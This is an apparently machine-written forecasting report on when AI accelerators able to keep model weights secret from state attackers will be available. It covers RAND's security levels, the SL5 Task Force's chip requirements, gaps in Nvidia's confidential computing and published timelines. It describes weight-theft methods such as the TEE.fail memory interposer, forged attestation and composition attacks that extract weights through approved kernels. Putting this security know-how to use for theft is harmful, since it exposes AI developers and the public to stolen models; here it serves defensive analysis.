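# When AI accelerators able to resist state attackers will be available

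## What is being forecast: the attacker, the security level and the meaning of "available"

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. This report forecasts when accelerators that can keep weights secret even from the most capable states will be available. The usual standard for such protection is Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels that the American research organisation RAND (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The forecast date depends heavily on how one defines "state attacker", "resist" and "available".

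Sella Nevo, the lead author of that study, explained in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024) why a thief would want weights in particular. Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away any refusals the developer built in.

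### What an accelerator does with the weights

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer mainly multiplies the incoming numbers by a large table of weights. An accelerator does these multiplications in parallel on thousands of small arithmetic units, with fast memory close by to supply the numbers. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) take up terabytes, so a developer normally spreads them over many accelerators that exchange intermediate results.

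Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, but not while the chip is multiplying with them, because the arithmetic units need the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, but it requires far too much extra computation to be practical for a frontier model. The accelerator therefore holds readable weights, and an attacker may try to reach them through the host computer's software, the chip's own firmware or a probe on the circuit board. An attacker may also use side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as heat, timing or power use. In Nevo's example from cryptography, squaring a number draws a different amount of power from multiplying two numbers, so a record of the power supply can reveal a secret key within minutes.

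Confidential computing is the general name for hardware that protects data while a processor works on it. The work takes place in a trusted execution environment, an isolated region that the machine's operator and its host software cannot read. Before sending anything valuable into that region, the owner of the weights wants proof that a genuine chip is at the other end, running the right code. Details differ between products, but the procedure usually runs like this:

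1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that should never leave it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small part of it, the root of trust, takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware before that firmware runs.
3. The owner of the weights sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, and this signed statement is an attestation.
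4. The owner checks the certificate and compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware.
5. If everything matches, the two sides agree on an encryption key, and the weights travel encrypted into the isolated region, where the chip decrypts them.

The whole chain depends on that private key and the circuits around it. If an attacker buys one chip, opens it in a laboratory and extracts the key, software can imitate the chip, pass the check and receive the weights, unless the owner has another way to tell where the chip is. Designers therefore add tamper protection, which resists physical attack, reveals it, or responds to it by erasing the keys. Firmware is another weakness, and Nevo said in 2024 that GPU firmware usually went unaudited.

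Tape-out is when a finished chip design goes to the factory. The manufacturer can still change firmware afterwards, but fixing a flaw in the root of trust's circuits or adding a missing tamper sensor requires a new version of the silicon. Designers therefore need to know what protection buyers want well before there is a product to buy.

### The attackers and the security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights. It sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources behind a single operation, and defined one security level to counter each category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the categories and renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for weights, to distinguish them from a parallel scale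 for research ideas.

| Category | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with some limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
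| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the very best such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An OC5 attacker also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. The budget may understate the threat because, as RAND points out, a state that already maintains a stock of unreported software flaws pays little extra to use one of them again.

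"State attacker" can therefore refer to two very different levels of attack. The leading states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An accelerator could resist a foreign intelligence service's routine operations and still be compromised by the same service if its government made the theft a priority. A forecast about "state-proof" chips needs to specify the category, because chips that resist OC4 could be available a good deal earlier than chips that resist OC5.

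The definition of SL5 is also weaker than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attacker, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". The weaker wording reflects disagreement among the people RAND consulted. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against everyone, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. They agreed much more about the lower levels.

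All of these definitions describe systems, and none of them describes a chip. The SL5 benchmark, a list of measures that experts regard as a minimum, makes this plain. It starts from everything in the lower levels and adds seventeen measures, of which perhaps five touch the design or supply of an accelerator:

- defences against side channels
- formal verification of key hardware, which means a mathematical proof that a circuit does what its specification requires
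- the disabling of most communication at the hardware level
- inference that always takes the same time, so that timing reveals nothing
- strict limits on who may supply hardware

The remainder includes a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, bodyguards for key staff, handling equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence, and eight independent layers of security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has a similar emphasis. Its protection comes from the layout of a whole facility, with strictly partitioned systems, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols between the parts.

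Even a perfect chip would not stop most of the attacks in the catalogue. RAND warns that spending on defenses against one class of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and that a single less secure copy of the weights undermines the protection of all the others. Insiders can be a large gap. Nevo calculates that if fifty employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Confidential computing reduces this risk because staff who run the machines no longer need to be able to read the weights, but it does not protect against the people who hold the decryption keys or approve firmware.

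The chip is still necessary because, from SL4 upwards, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and wants the critical security assumptions implemented in hardware. For SL5, it recommends developing devices like hardware security modules, with an interface made for machine learning. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys on request but never reveals them. This recommendation is the study's closest description of an SL5 accelerator.

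An "SL5 accelerator" therefore means a chip that would not be the weak point in a system that otherwise meets SL5. The closest thing to a specification is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, which includes requirements for chips. An accelerator that met those requirements would be SL5-capable, though no organization currently certifies chips against them. Such a chip would protect only model weights. It would not protect the techniques behind the models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study, because employees can remember those techniques when they leave a laboratory.

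### Whether anything can "resist" a state

In the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a time when AI speeds up AI research tenfold, one commenter wrote that developers would by then need "fully state proof" security against theft of the weights, and equated this with SL5. Another commenter, jbash, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such security exists, and that arguably nothing is fully proof against anything. He also objected to security levels in general, because the documents that define them tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, and even perfect enforcement would not help where the policy has holes.

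The first commenter replaced the word "fully" with a definition, which was an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. When jbash asked whether "top priority" meant as important as the survival of the state, the commenter narrowed it to one of the year's three highest-priority cyber attacks, which is roughly OC5.

Jbash still did not think it reasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in active use against such an attacker for two years. He thought the benchmark omitted several standard espionage techniques. He also expected organisations to refuse the measures on isolation and supply chains, install something much weaker, and call it equivalent. That prediction is about adoption, and it could come true even if a suitable chip were on sale.

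The definition lets a forecast answer the question with a date. If "resist" meant that no state could ever succeed, the answer would be "never" for any chip, regardless of what anyone learned about engineering. Once the attacker, the period and the required probability are specified, jbash and his opponent disagree about whether a probability is above or below 80%, and evidence from tests or past break-ins can raise or lower the estimate.

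If the risk is constant over time, an 80% chance of keeping the weights for two years implies a risk of about 11% a year, and a 90% chance implies about 5%. Over five years, the chance of keeping them falls to between 57 and 77%. If three states each mount a campaign of this kind independently, the chance that all three fail over two years is between 51 and 73%. RAND similarly warns that its estimates of how feasible each attack is concern a single operation, and that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

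The same method gives the maximum risk that the chip can add, which depends on how secure the rest of the facility is. Suppose that staff, network and building together leave a 10% chance of theft over two years. An accelerator that adds an independent risk of 5% brings the defender's chance of success to 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, which is within the range. In the same facility, an accelerator that adds 15% brings it to about 77%, which fails the test.

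The two-year window suits a concern about competition between states, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. It is too short for Nevo's main worry, which is that a model could help someone do something terrible, because the model can still do so after its developer has released a better one. Nobody may ever learn whether the defence held, either. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Two years without a known theft would therefore be weak evidence of security, so a forecaster has to settle for observable events, such as a chip meeting written requirements or surviving a serious laboratory attack.

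### Five things that "available" can mean

Even with the attacker and the standard fixed, "available" could mean that a design with the necessary features has taped out, that the first units have reached customers, or that independent testers have confirmed that the protection works. It could also mean that one developer is running a weight enclave on the chips (an isolated network in a single facility that holds the protected weights and the machines that use them), or that such chips provide most of the computing power behind frontier models.

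An invented accelerator, the K1, shows how far apart these can lie. The dates are made up and are not estimates.

| Event | Date for the K1 | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Design with the features tapes out | March 2028 | The manufacturer and its factory |
| First units ship | June 2029 | Customers, and soon the public |
| One weight enclave runs on them | November 2031 | The developer, perhaps its government |
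| Independent testers confirm the protection | June 2032 | Anyone, if the testers publish |
| Most frontier compute runs on them | 2035 | Analysts, by estimate |

In this story, testers received the first units in 2029 and extracted a private key from an opened chip a few months later. The flaw was in the circuits, so the manufacturer had to tape out a corrected version, which shipped in 2031. One developer built its enclave at once, before tests had confirmed that the new version was secure. Other buyers kept their existing accelerators until these had earned back their price.

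A forecaster who said 2028 and one who said 2035 could both claim to have been right about the K1. The earlier claim would mean little, because the design that taped out in 2028 had every feature on the list but did not protect the weights. The year of first shipment is a poor measure for the same reason. Manufacturers are most likely to announce tape-out and first shipment, so these are the events most easily mistaken for the arrival of protection.

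The date that matters depends on which model one wants to protect. RAND distinguishes five settings where weights need protection: training, research, a company's internal use, service to the public, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer that keeps one dangerous model for internal use can put every copy in a single enclave and needs only enough secure chips to fill it, though it must also have trained the model under comparable protection. A developer that serves the same model to millions of people from ordinary accelerators leaves copies that are easier to steal. For that model, the K1 arrives in 2035, or whenever no unprotected machine holds the weights any longer.

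## What the hardware must do, and how far current accelerators fall short

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the draft standard that defines an SL5-capable accelerator. It was written by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that has worked since March 2025 with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft adds to a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nvidia's accelerators already meet a good part of the draft on paper. They fall short mainly because they depend on the host computer's central processor (CPU) and because Nvidia does not claim that they can stop a skilled physical attack.

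The draft is version 0.1, and the SL5 Task Force expects to revise it considerably. The online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on June 4, 2026, but the wording of the accelerator passage in the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* has not changed since March. Nine of the 43 controls set requirements for the accelerator itself. Most of the others concern buildings, networks, staff and suppliers.

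### The requirements and the attacks they stop

An attacker who controls the host computer could add a counterfeit accelerator to a group and collect its share of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require a root of trust inside each chip, with an identity key set by the manufacturer (for example, by burning microscopic fuses) and key storage that the host cannot read. Accelerators must also verify one another's identity before they exchange data, without relying on the host.

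The chip must start only with firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the host. Firmware controls all the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could switch them off. This makes the manufacturer's signing key a very valuable target. For encrypted connections between buildings, the Task Force wants two devices from different suppliers in series, so that one supplier's mistake does not expose the data. Accelerators have no such second safeguard, and an OC5 attacker with years to work could attack the manufacturer instead of the AI developer.

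Memory isolation protects against the host as well. In an ordinary server, the host can read and write an accelerator's memory directly, which makes loading data easy but also lets a compromised host easily copy the weights. The draft requires the accelerator to control this access in hardware, so even the most privileged host software cannot override it. The accelerator must block the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and must finish encrypting its results before restoring access. Otherwise, the host would have a brief chance to read the unencrypted data.

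Parts of the model and its intermediate results also travel between accelerators, over links such as Nvidia's NVLink. Someone with a probe on such a link could collect data without breaking into any chip. The draft requires the hardware to encrypt this traffic, as well as whatever passes between the accelerator and the outside world.

Tamper protection is the hardest requirement to satisfy. The draft requires it wherever data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and their memory as well as the root of trust. The requirement also covers design and manufacture, because an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other measure.

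The draft does not specify how strong this protection must be. Thiergart and colleagues mention sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase sensitive data, but they leave the choice to each organisation's risk assessment. They do require a specific level of validation for network encryptors (Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic devices). They also ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators on delivery, but buyers could run all the tests they name, which cover memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware, without opening a chip. A manufacturer could therefore add a few sensors, pass the delivery tests and claim to meet the draft with a chip that a state laboratory could still defeat.

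The accelerator must also verify a signature on every program it runs, including the small ones, called operators or kernels, that carry out single steps such as a multiplication. This prevents a compromised host from loading a program written to copy out the weights. The host can still choose the order in which the approved programs run and the inputs they receive, and that may be enough to extract the weights.

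Suppose one approved program multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers and returns the result to the host. Every language model needs such a multiplication. If the list is a one followed by zeros, the result is the table's first column, and moving the one to second place gives the second column. For a table with 10,000 columns, 10,000 permitted calls return every weight. Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of theft a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest firmware that checks the sequence of operations, or larger approved programs that never release intermediate results, but they are unsure whether either would work for training and other real workloads.

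RAND's benchmark for SL5 also includes defences against side channels, but the draft has no separate chip requirement for them. The Task Force uses the building and a shielded enclosure around each rack in the weight enclave to limit electromagnetic emissions. The enclosure must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Relying on shielding instead of the chip is reasonable inside an enclave, but the same chip in an ordinary data centre would have no such shield.

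### What current products offer

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with Hopper and kept it in Blackwell and in Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026. Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes how the two older generations work. Nvidia fuses a key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU will not start with firmware that Nvidia has not signed. In confidential mode, the GPU also disables a common debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. These features match the draft's requirements for identity and firmware fairly closely.

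Current accelerators fall short on isolation. A Hopper or Blackwell GPU in confidential mode needs a CPU with its own trusted execution environment (TEE), either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study based on an audit of Nvidia's drivers and software, reports that the GPU feature "cannot operate independently".

The reason is that much of the work happens in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software computer that runs on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that once attestation succeeds, the owner can send the model's decryption key to this virtual machine. The driver there shares a session key with the GPU and sends it encrypted data. The CPU therefore holds the key to the weights before the GPU has received anything, and an attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE can obtain the weights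 without attacking the GPU. In the Task Force's design, the weights arrive encrypted from their origin and only the accelerator decrypts them.

The table compares the draft's requirements with what is known about each product. "Claimed" means Nvidia states the feature in its documents. "Not established" means neither a manufacturer's statement nor a test is available.

| Requirement | Nvidia Hopper | Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia Rubin | AMD Instinct, Google TPU, AWS Trainium |
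|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key and attestation | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed for the whole rack | Not established |
| Signed firmware only | Claimed | Claimed | Attestation covers firmware; enforcement not established | Not established |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | No, needs an Intel or AMD CPU's TEE | No, needs an Intel or AMD CPU's TEE | No, the TEE spans CPUs and GPUs | TPU: no confidential computing, according to one essay. Others not established |
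| Encrypted links between accelerators | No, in the eight-GPU mode | Claimed for up to eight GPUs | Claimed for the whole rack | Not established |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | No, "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope | No, "sophisticated" physical attacks are out of scope | Not established | Not established |
| Signed workload programs, verified by the accelerator | Not established | No, depends on the CPU's TEE | Attestation covers the workload; enforcement not established | Not established |
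| Defence against composition attacks | None | None | Not established | Not established |

Links between chips show the clearest progress. On Hopper, eight GPUs can work together in a protected mode, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Nvidia says it removed the encryption to improve performance. Blackwell encrypts the links for up to eight GPUs, and Rubin extends this to the whole rack, including the connections between CPUs and GPUs.

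The loss of speed also looks modest. When Nvidia ran Qwen 3.5, a large open model, on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, throughput was 1.0 to 7.5% lower with confidential computing than without it, depending on the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. Speed is therefore a weak reason for a developer to switch the protection off when serving a model. The test covered only inference (running a finished model), so it doesn't show how much training would slow down.

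Nvidia excludes only some physical attacks from its threat model, although Thiergart and colleagues write in the draft standard that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper puts "basic" physical attacks in scope, such as those using interposers, which are devices that sit on a connection and read what passes. It puts "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope without saying exactly where the boundary lies. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal notes, ksayid puts opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside it out of scope, and adds that everything in the GPU's protected memory is unencrypted. Personal notes are a weak source for Nvidia's policy, but this reading fits the white paper. An OC5 attacker would have the equipment and time for this kind of attack.

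Rubin changes the dependence on the CPU but does not remove it. Nvidia's technical description of the platform presents a single TEE that spans the rack's Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs. Nvidia designs both chips, so the owner of the weights no longer has to trust Intel or AMD too. However, the CPU is still inside the TEE, and a flaw in it could expose the weights. A shared TEE therefore does not meet the draft's requirement that the accelerator protect itself whatever happens to the host.

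A table in the same description lists confidential computing as "supported" on Vera and "NA" on Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU. Since a Blackwell GPU needs a CPU with a TEE, racks that pair Blackwell with Grace apparently cannot run the full confidential mode, even though their GPUs have the necessary circuits. Nvidia says that many of today's largest AI deployments run on its Blackwell racks. A count of Blackwell GPUs would therefore overstate how much computing power could use this protection today.

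Nvidia's section on Rubin's confidential computing lists encrypted links and attestation, including a form of attestation that works without an outside connection, which an isolated weight enclave would need. The section contains no threat model and no claim about physical attack, so it does not show that Rubin resists someone who opens the package. Until Nvidia publishes a threat model or an outside laboratory tests the chip, the safest assumption is that "sophisticated" attacks remain out of scope.

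There is far less evidence about the other manufacturers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack essay by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, but this is not a statement from Google and could be out of date. VentureBeat, a trade publication, contrasts Nvidia's approach with AMD's upcoming Helios rack, which prioritizes open standards for links and networks, but this does not establish what protections AMD's Instinct chips have. There is even less evidence about AWS Trainium, Amazon's own accelerator.

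This uncertainty matters because developers no longer rely on one kind of chip. According to the Substack essay, Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. A developer that wants SL5 for a model would have to restrict it to the one or two kinds of accelerator that meet the requirements, because the least secure copy is the easiest to steal.

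### What published attacks have shown

Nvidia's decision to rely on the CPU became more worrying in October 2025, when researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 of parts to build a device that sits between a server's memory modules and its motherboard and records the traffic. Intel's and AMD's CPUs encrypt this traffic, but the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys from both companies' TEEs, including keys that sign attestations. They could then defeat the attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing, so that an unprotected workload appeared protected.

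Two other attacks from that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against DDR4, an older type of memory. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50. TEE.fail mattered more for AI because it worked against DDR5, the memory in current servers, and against the TEEs that Nvidia's GPUs depend on.

Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks of this kind were already outside what their TEEs are meant to stop, and AMD said it had no plans for a mitigation. Nertney and Mandakolathur, however, name protection against interposers on DDR memory as one of Nvidia's goals. The DDR memory belongs to the CPU, so Nvidia can achieve this goal only through Intel's and AMD's encryption, which those companies do not guarantee against such a device. A customer who read only Nvidia's white paper could reasonably believe that the combined system was safe from TEE.fail.

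In RAND's scheme, a budget of $1,000 belongs to OC1, the lowest category of attacker. That somewhat understates what the attack required, because the budget covers the parts but not the time of the specialists who devised it. But an OC5 operation may spend up to $1 billion and can employ many specialists of the same quality. A system that fails against $1,000 of equipment is therefore a long way from SL5. It may be even further away than this attack shows, because the researchers had no reason to try anything more expensive once they had the keys.

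The damage from such an attack depends on where the machine is. The attacker needs physical access to a server, but can steal an attestation key from any server of the right type, including one the attacker has bought. A developer that sends weights to rented machines in many data centres is badly exposed to forged attestations. In the Task Force's weight enclave, an outside machine with a forged identity has no network connection to reach the weights, and nobody is allowed to be alone in the room with the servers. The attacker would need an insider, or would have to tamper with a server before delivery. The enclave therefore provides some protection that the chips lack, and tamper-resistant chips would matter most if its guards or suppliers failed.

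TEE.fail attacked the CPU's memory and did not open an Nvidia GPU, so it does not show how hard it is to extract a key from the GPU itself. The GPU's memory sits inside the same package as its compute cores, where a device that plugs in between a module and a socket cannot reach it. A laboratory would need other and probably more expensive methods. TEE.fail also did not test Rubin's Vera CPU, which uses a different type of memory. That memory comes in replaceable modules, which are easier to service than soldered memory and may also be easier to tap, though this would need to be tested.

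A lack of published attacks on a chip is very weak evidence that the chip is secure. Outside researchers can rarely buy and open an accelerator that a cloud company keeps in its own data centres, so TPUs and Trainium may look more secure than Nvidia's GPUs only because fewer people have been able to attack them. State laboratories have better equipment and do not publish their successes. Forecasters can therefore move the expected date later with some confidence after a published attack, but should hardly move it earlier after a year without one.

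Other studies have examined Nvidia's system without probing any hardware. The security company CENSUS tested attestation on Nvidia H100 GPUs (the Hopper generation) with Intel CPUs in Google's cloud. The core procedure worked as expected, but the testers could not independently verify the firmware that the whole chain of trust depends on, and they found that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the same technology, Nvidia's effort to keep old software working means that data passes between the CPU and GPU along several paths, each with its own format and protection, which gives attackers more places to look for a mistake. These findings make a claim of SL5 harder to support, because nobody outside Nvidia can check some of the parts that matter most, though they do not amount to a theft of weights.

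### Which gaps need new silicon

An update to chips that customers already own could close some of these gaps, while others need a different package or a new chip. The classification below is inferred from how the features work. Nvidia's engineers know what their circuits can already do and might classify some gaps differently.

| Gap | Likely fix | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator does not itself verify every workload program | Firmware | Whether the chip's control processor can check signatures quickly enough |
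| Composition attacks | Firmware or restricted workload software | Whether training and research can run within fixed sequences |
| Isolation depends on a CPU's TEE | Firmware, possibly new silicon | Whether existing circuits can shut out the host without the CPU's help |
| Unencrypted links on Hopper | New silicon | Already closed for buyers of Blackwell or Rubin |
| Probes on the CPU's memory | New CPU silicon or packaging | Whether the CPU stays in the path of the weights |
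| Opened packages and probes on the accelerator's own memory | Packaging and new silicon | How much heat, cabling and maintenance the protection must allow |
| Firmware that outsiders cannot verify | Disclosure by the manufacturer | Nvidia's willingness to open its code to inspection |

Isolation is the most important of the uncertain cases. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the CPU is untrusted, which shows that the idea can work in principle. Nvidia's GPUs already decrypt incoming data, encrypt outgoing data and store secret keys, so a firmware update might provide much of the isolation if the chip can also refuse the host's requests on its own. If the circuits allow the CPU to override the GPU, a new chip is needed. A firmware solution would also prevent attacks such as TEE.fail from exposing the weights,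 because the CPU would no longer handle them in readable form.

Hardware security modules usually rely on their packaging to resist physical attack, such as a sealed case with sensors that erase the keys when they detect tampering. An AI accelerator is much harder to enclose. Rubin's racks need liquid cooling and very fast connections between all their GPUs, and any sealed case would have to let the coolant and connections through. Nvidia also designed the trays so that technicians can replace them while the rest of the rack keeps working. A sensor that erased the keys whenever a tray was opened would also erase them during routine repairs. If technicians could switch the sensor off for repairs, an attacker could bribe one to disable it.

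Better packaging would also leave the weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. Encrypting them requires extra circuits between the memory and the compute cores, fast enough not to slow the computation. Sensors inside the chip, and circuits that quickly erase data when a sensor is triggered, must also be built into the silicon. Developing these features takes years, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to write the requirements into purchase contracts while a chip is still being designed. They list as an open question whether accelerators that meet the draft will be available in time.

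## Published estimates and targets

Researchers and the SL5 Task Force have published several dates for SL5, most of them between late 2027 and the end of 2029. These dates are for securing a whole company or facility, so a buyer cannot tell from them when an SL5-capable accelerator will be on sale. Most are also goals, and the people who set them may not expect to meet them.

### Forecasts, targets and conditional estimates

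A forecast is what someone expects to happen. A target is a date someone is working towards. A conditional estimate is how long a job is expected to take if somebody started and funded it.

Suppose an engineer at a chip company thinks a tamper-resistant package would take four years to develop once she has a budget. Her manager wants the package in the company's 2031 product and announces that year. An outside analyst doubts that the company will approve the budget soon, expects delays, and predicts 2034. All three could be reasonable, because the engineer is estimating development time once funded, the manager is setting a target, and the analyst is forecasting when the package will actually be ready.

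Only the analyst's date is a prediction that events can prove wrong. The manager's date of 2031 for the package is a target, and the manager may have set it knowing the odds were poor. Nobody can test the engineer's estimate until the company funds the work, and each year without funding makes the implied date a year later.

### How long the work would take

"Achieving SL5 is currently not possible," RAND wrote in 2024. The obstacle was mainly engineering. RAND excluded from its SL5 benchmark any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, but several of the remaining measures still needed development. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to put all of them in place. The only timing RAND gave in its conclusion was that some of the efforts "may require years to implement".

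RAND was more optimistic about confidential computing. Many of the experts it consulted saw it as the next step, and RAND judged it feasible in the near term, though not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND's benchmarks already require confidential computing at SL4, so its spread through Nvidia's products since mid-2024 is progress towards SL4. It is much weaker evidence of when the additional protection for SL5 will arrive.

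Jeffrey Ladish gave a more specific figure in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global: Bay Area in February 2024. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and had worked on security at Anthropic. He said RAND's work suggested that some of the necessary research and development might take "as long as five years". He was referring to RAND's 2023 interim report, since the full study had not yet appeared. He added that he did not know enough to judge the number and hoped someone would prove it wrong.

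SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article about the full study, likewise reports that the necessary measures could take five years to deploy. The magazine interviewed two of the study's authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, for the article. Its two examples of these measures are a set of isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that decrypts weights for inference but never lets the decrypted weights out. The hardware example comes closer to an estimate for an SL5 accelerator than anything else published about the five-year figure.

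The meaning of the figure changed as people repeated it. Ladish gave it as an upper limit for part of the research. An automatically generated summary below the published talk described it as five years of research and development for all of SL5, and SecurityWeek applied the five years to deployment. If the five years cover only research, a manufacturer would still have to design, produce and ship a chip, which could add several years. All three versions trace back to RAND, so they amount to one estimate.

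The calendar date also depends on when the work starts. Five years from the interim report is 2028, and five years from the full study is 2029. If serious work on the missing chip features begins only in January 2027, the five years end in January 2032. The actual date may fall in between, because manufacturers have already done some of the work for their own reasons. Nvidia, for example, has encrypted the links between its GPUs. It has made no comparable public claim that its chips resist someone who opens the package, so a forecaster has less reason to assume that the five years have already started for that feature.

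Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposed a national effort to give the United States the option of SL5. He wrote that if national security depended on it tomorrow, the country would still be years away from protecting AI systems against hostile states. Under the plan in the web edition, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the White House would coordinate the effort across government over the next two to three years, until 2027 or 2028.

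Those two to three years are the period for which Nevo wants government agencies to set priorities together, not the time until SL5 hardware exists. For hardware, he gives no date but asks for research that reaches at least Technology Readiness Level (TRL) 5. NASA devised the TRL scale, which runs from 1 to 9 and measures how close a technology is to routine use. The examples below apply it to an imagined sensor that erases an accelerator's keys when someone drills into the package.

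| TRL | What developers have shown | Example: a tamper sensor for an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A basic principle and a possible use | A paper proposes a mesh of fine wires that breaks when someone drills through it |
| 3–4 | A proof of concept, then parts that work together in a laboratory | A test chip on a bench erases a key when a drill cuts the mesh |
| 5 | Parts that work together in realistic conditions | The mesh and the erasing circuit work in a hot, liquid-cooled package without false alarms |
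| 6–7 | A prototype in realistic conditions, then in real use | Prototype accelerators with the sensor run a model in a test rack, then in a data centre |
| 8–9 | A finished and qualified product, then a record of successful use | The accelerator passes its tests, ships, and runs for years |

Research that stops at TRL 5 shows that the sensor can work under realistic conditions, but does not produce an accelerator that a developer can buy. Even if a national effort had started in 2025 and reached TRL 5 in 2028, a manufacturer would still have to build the result into a product. Nevo calls for "at least" TRL 5 and would prefer a higher level, because he wants the research to bridge the gap between the laboratory and commercial development.

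Nevo also recommends that US government agencies license or release what they can of their anti-tamper technology, and fund its transfer into ordinary chip design. The government has declined to share some of this technology because it is sensitive. The recommendation could save more time, because a manufacturer could skip several of the early levels in the table if the government's methods suit an accelerator. But a method that protects a small military device may not work with the heat and cabling of an AI rack.

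For buildings, Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and finally full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. All of this depends on government action, so his proposal implies no date if the government does nothing.

In August 2026 RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes an SL5 facility and claims that it "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The facility would only run finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. The claim is therefore consistent with RAND's 2024 statement, which considered everything a company does with a model, including serving it over the internet. RAND recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping, so "today" refers to when work could start.

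The claim still weakens the case that the accelerator is the bottleneck. If RAND is right, a government that wants to run one finished model in isolation could have a facility that qualifies as SL5 before any chip meets the Task Force's full list. A developer that wants to train new models or experiment on existing ones could not use this design, and would have to wait for better chips or find another way to protect its models.

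### The Task Force's 2028/2029 target

The best-developed target comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Lisa Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk given on 30 May 2025, described the task force's mission as giving American AI companies the option to deploy SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. Three years from the talk is May 2028.

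In the same talk she said the necessary infrastructure work had to happen within one to two years, or by May 2027 at the latest. She thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. The three-year target was therefore at least a year later than the date by which she thought companies would need the protection. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late" but believed it could still succeed.

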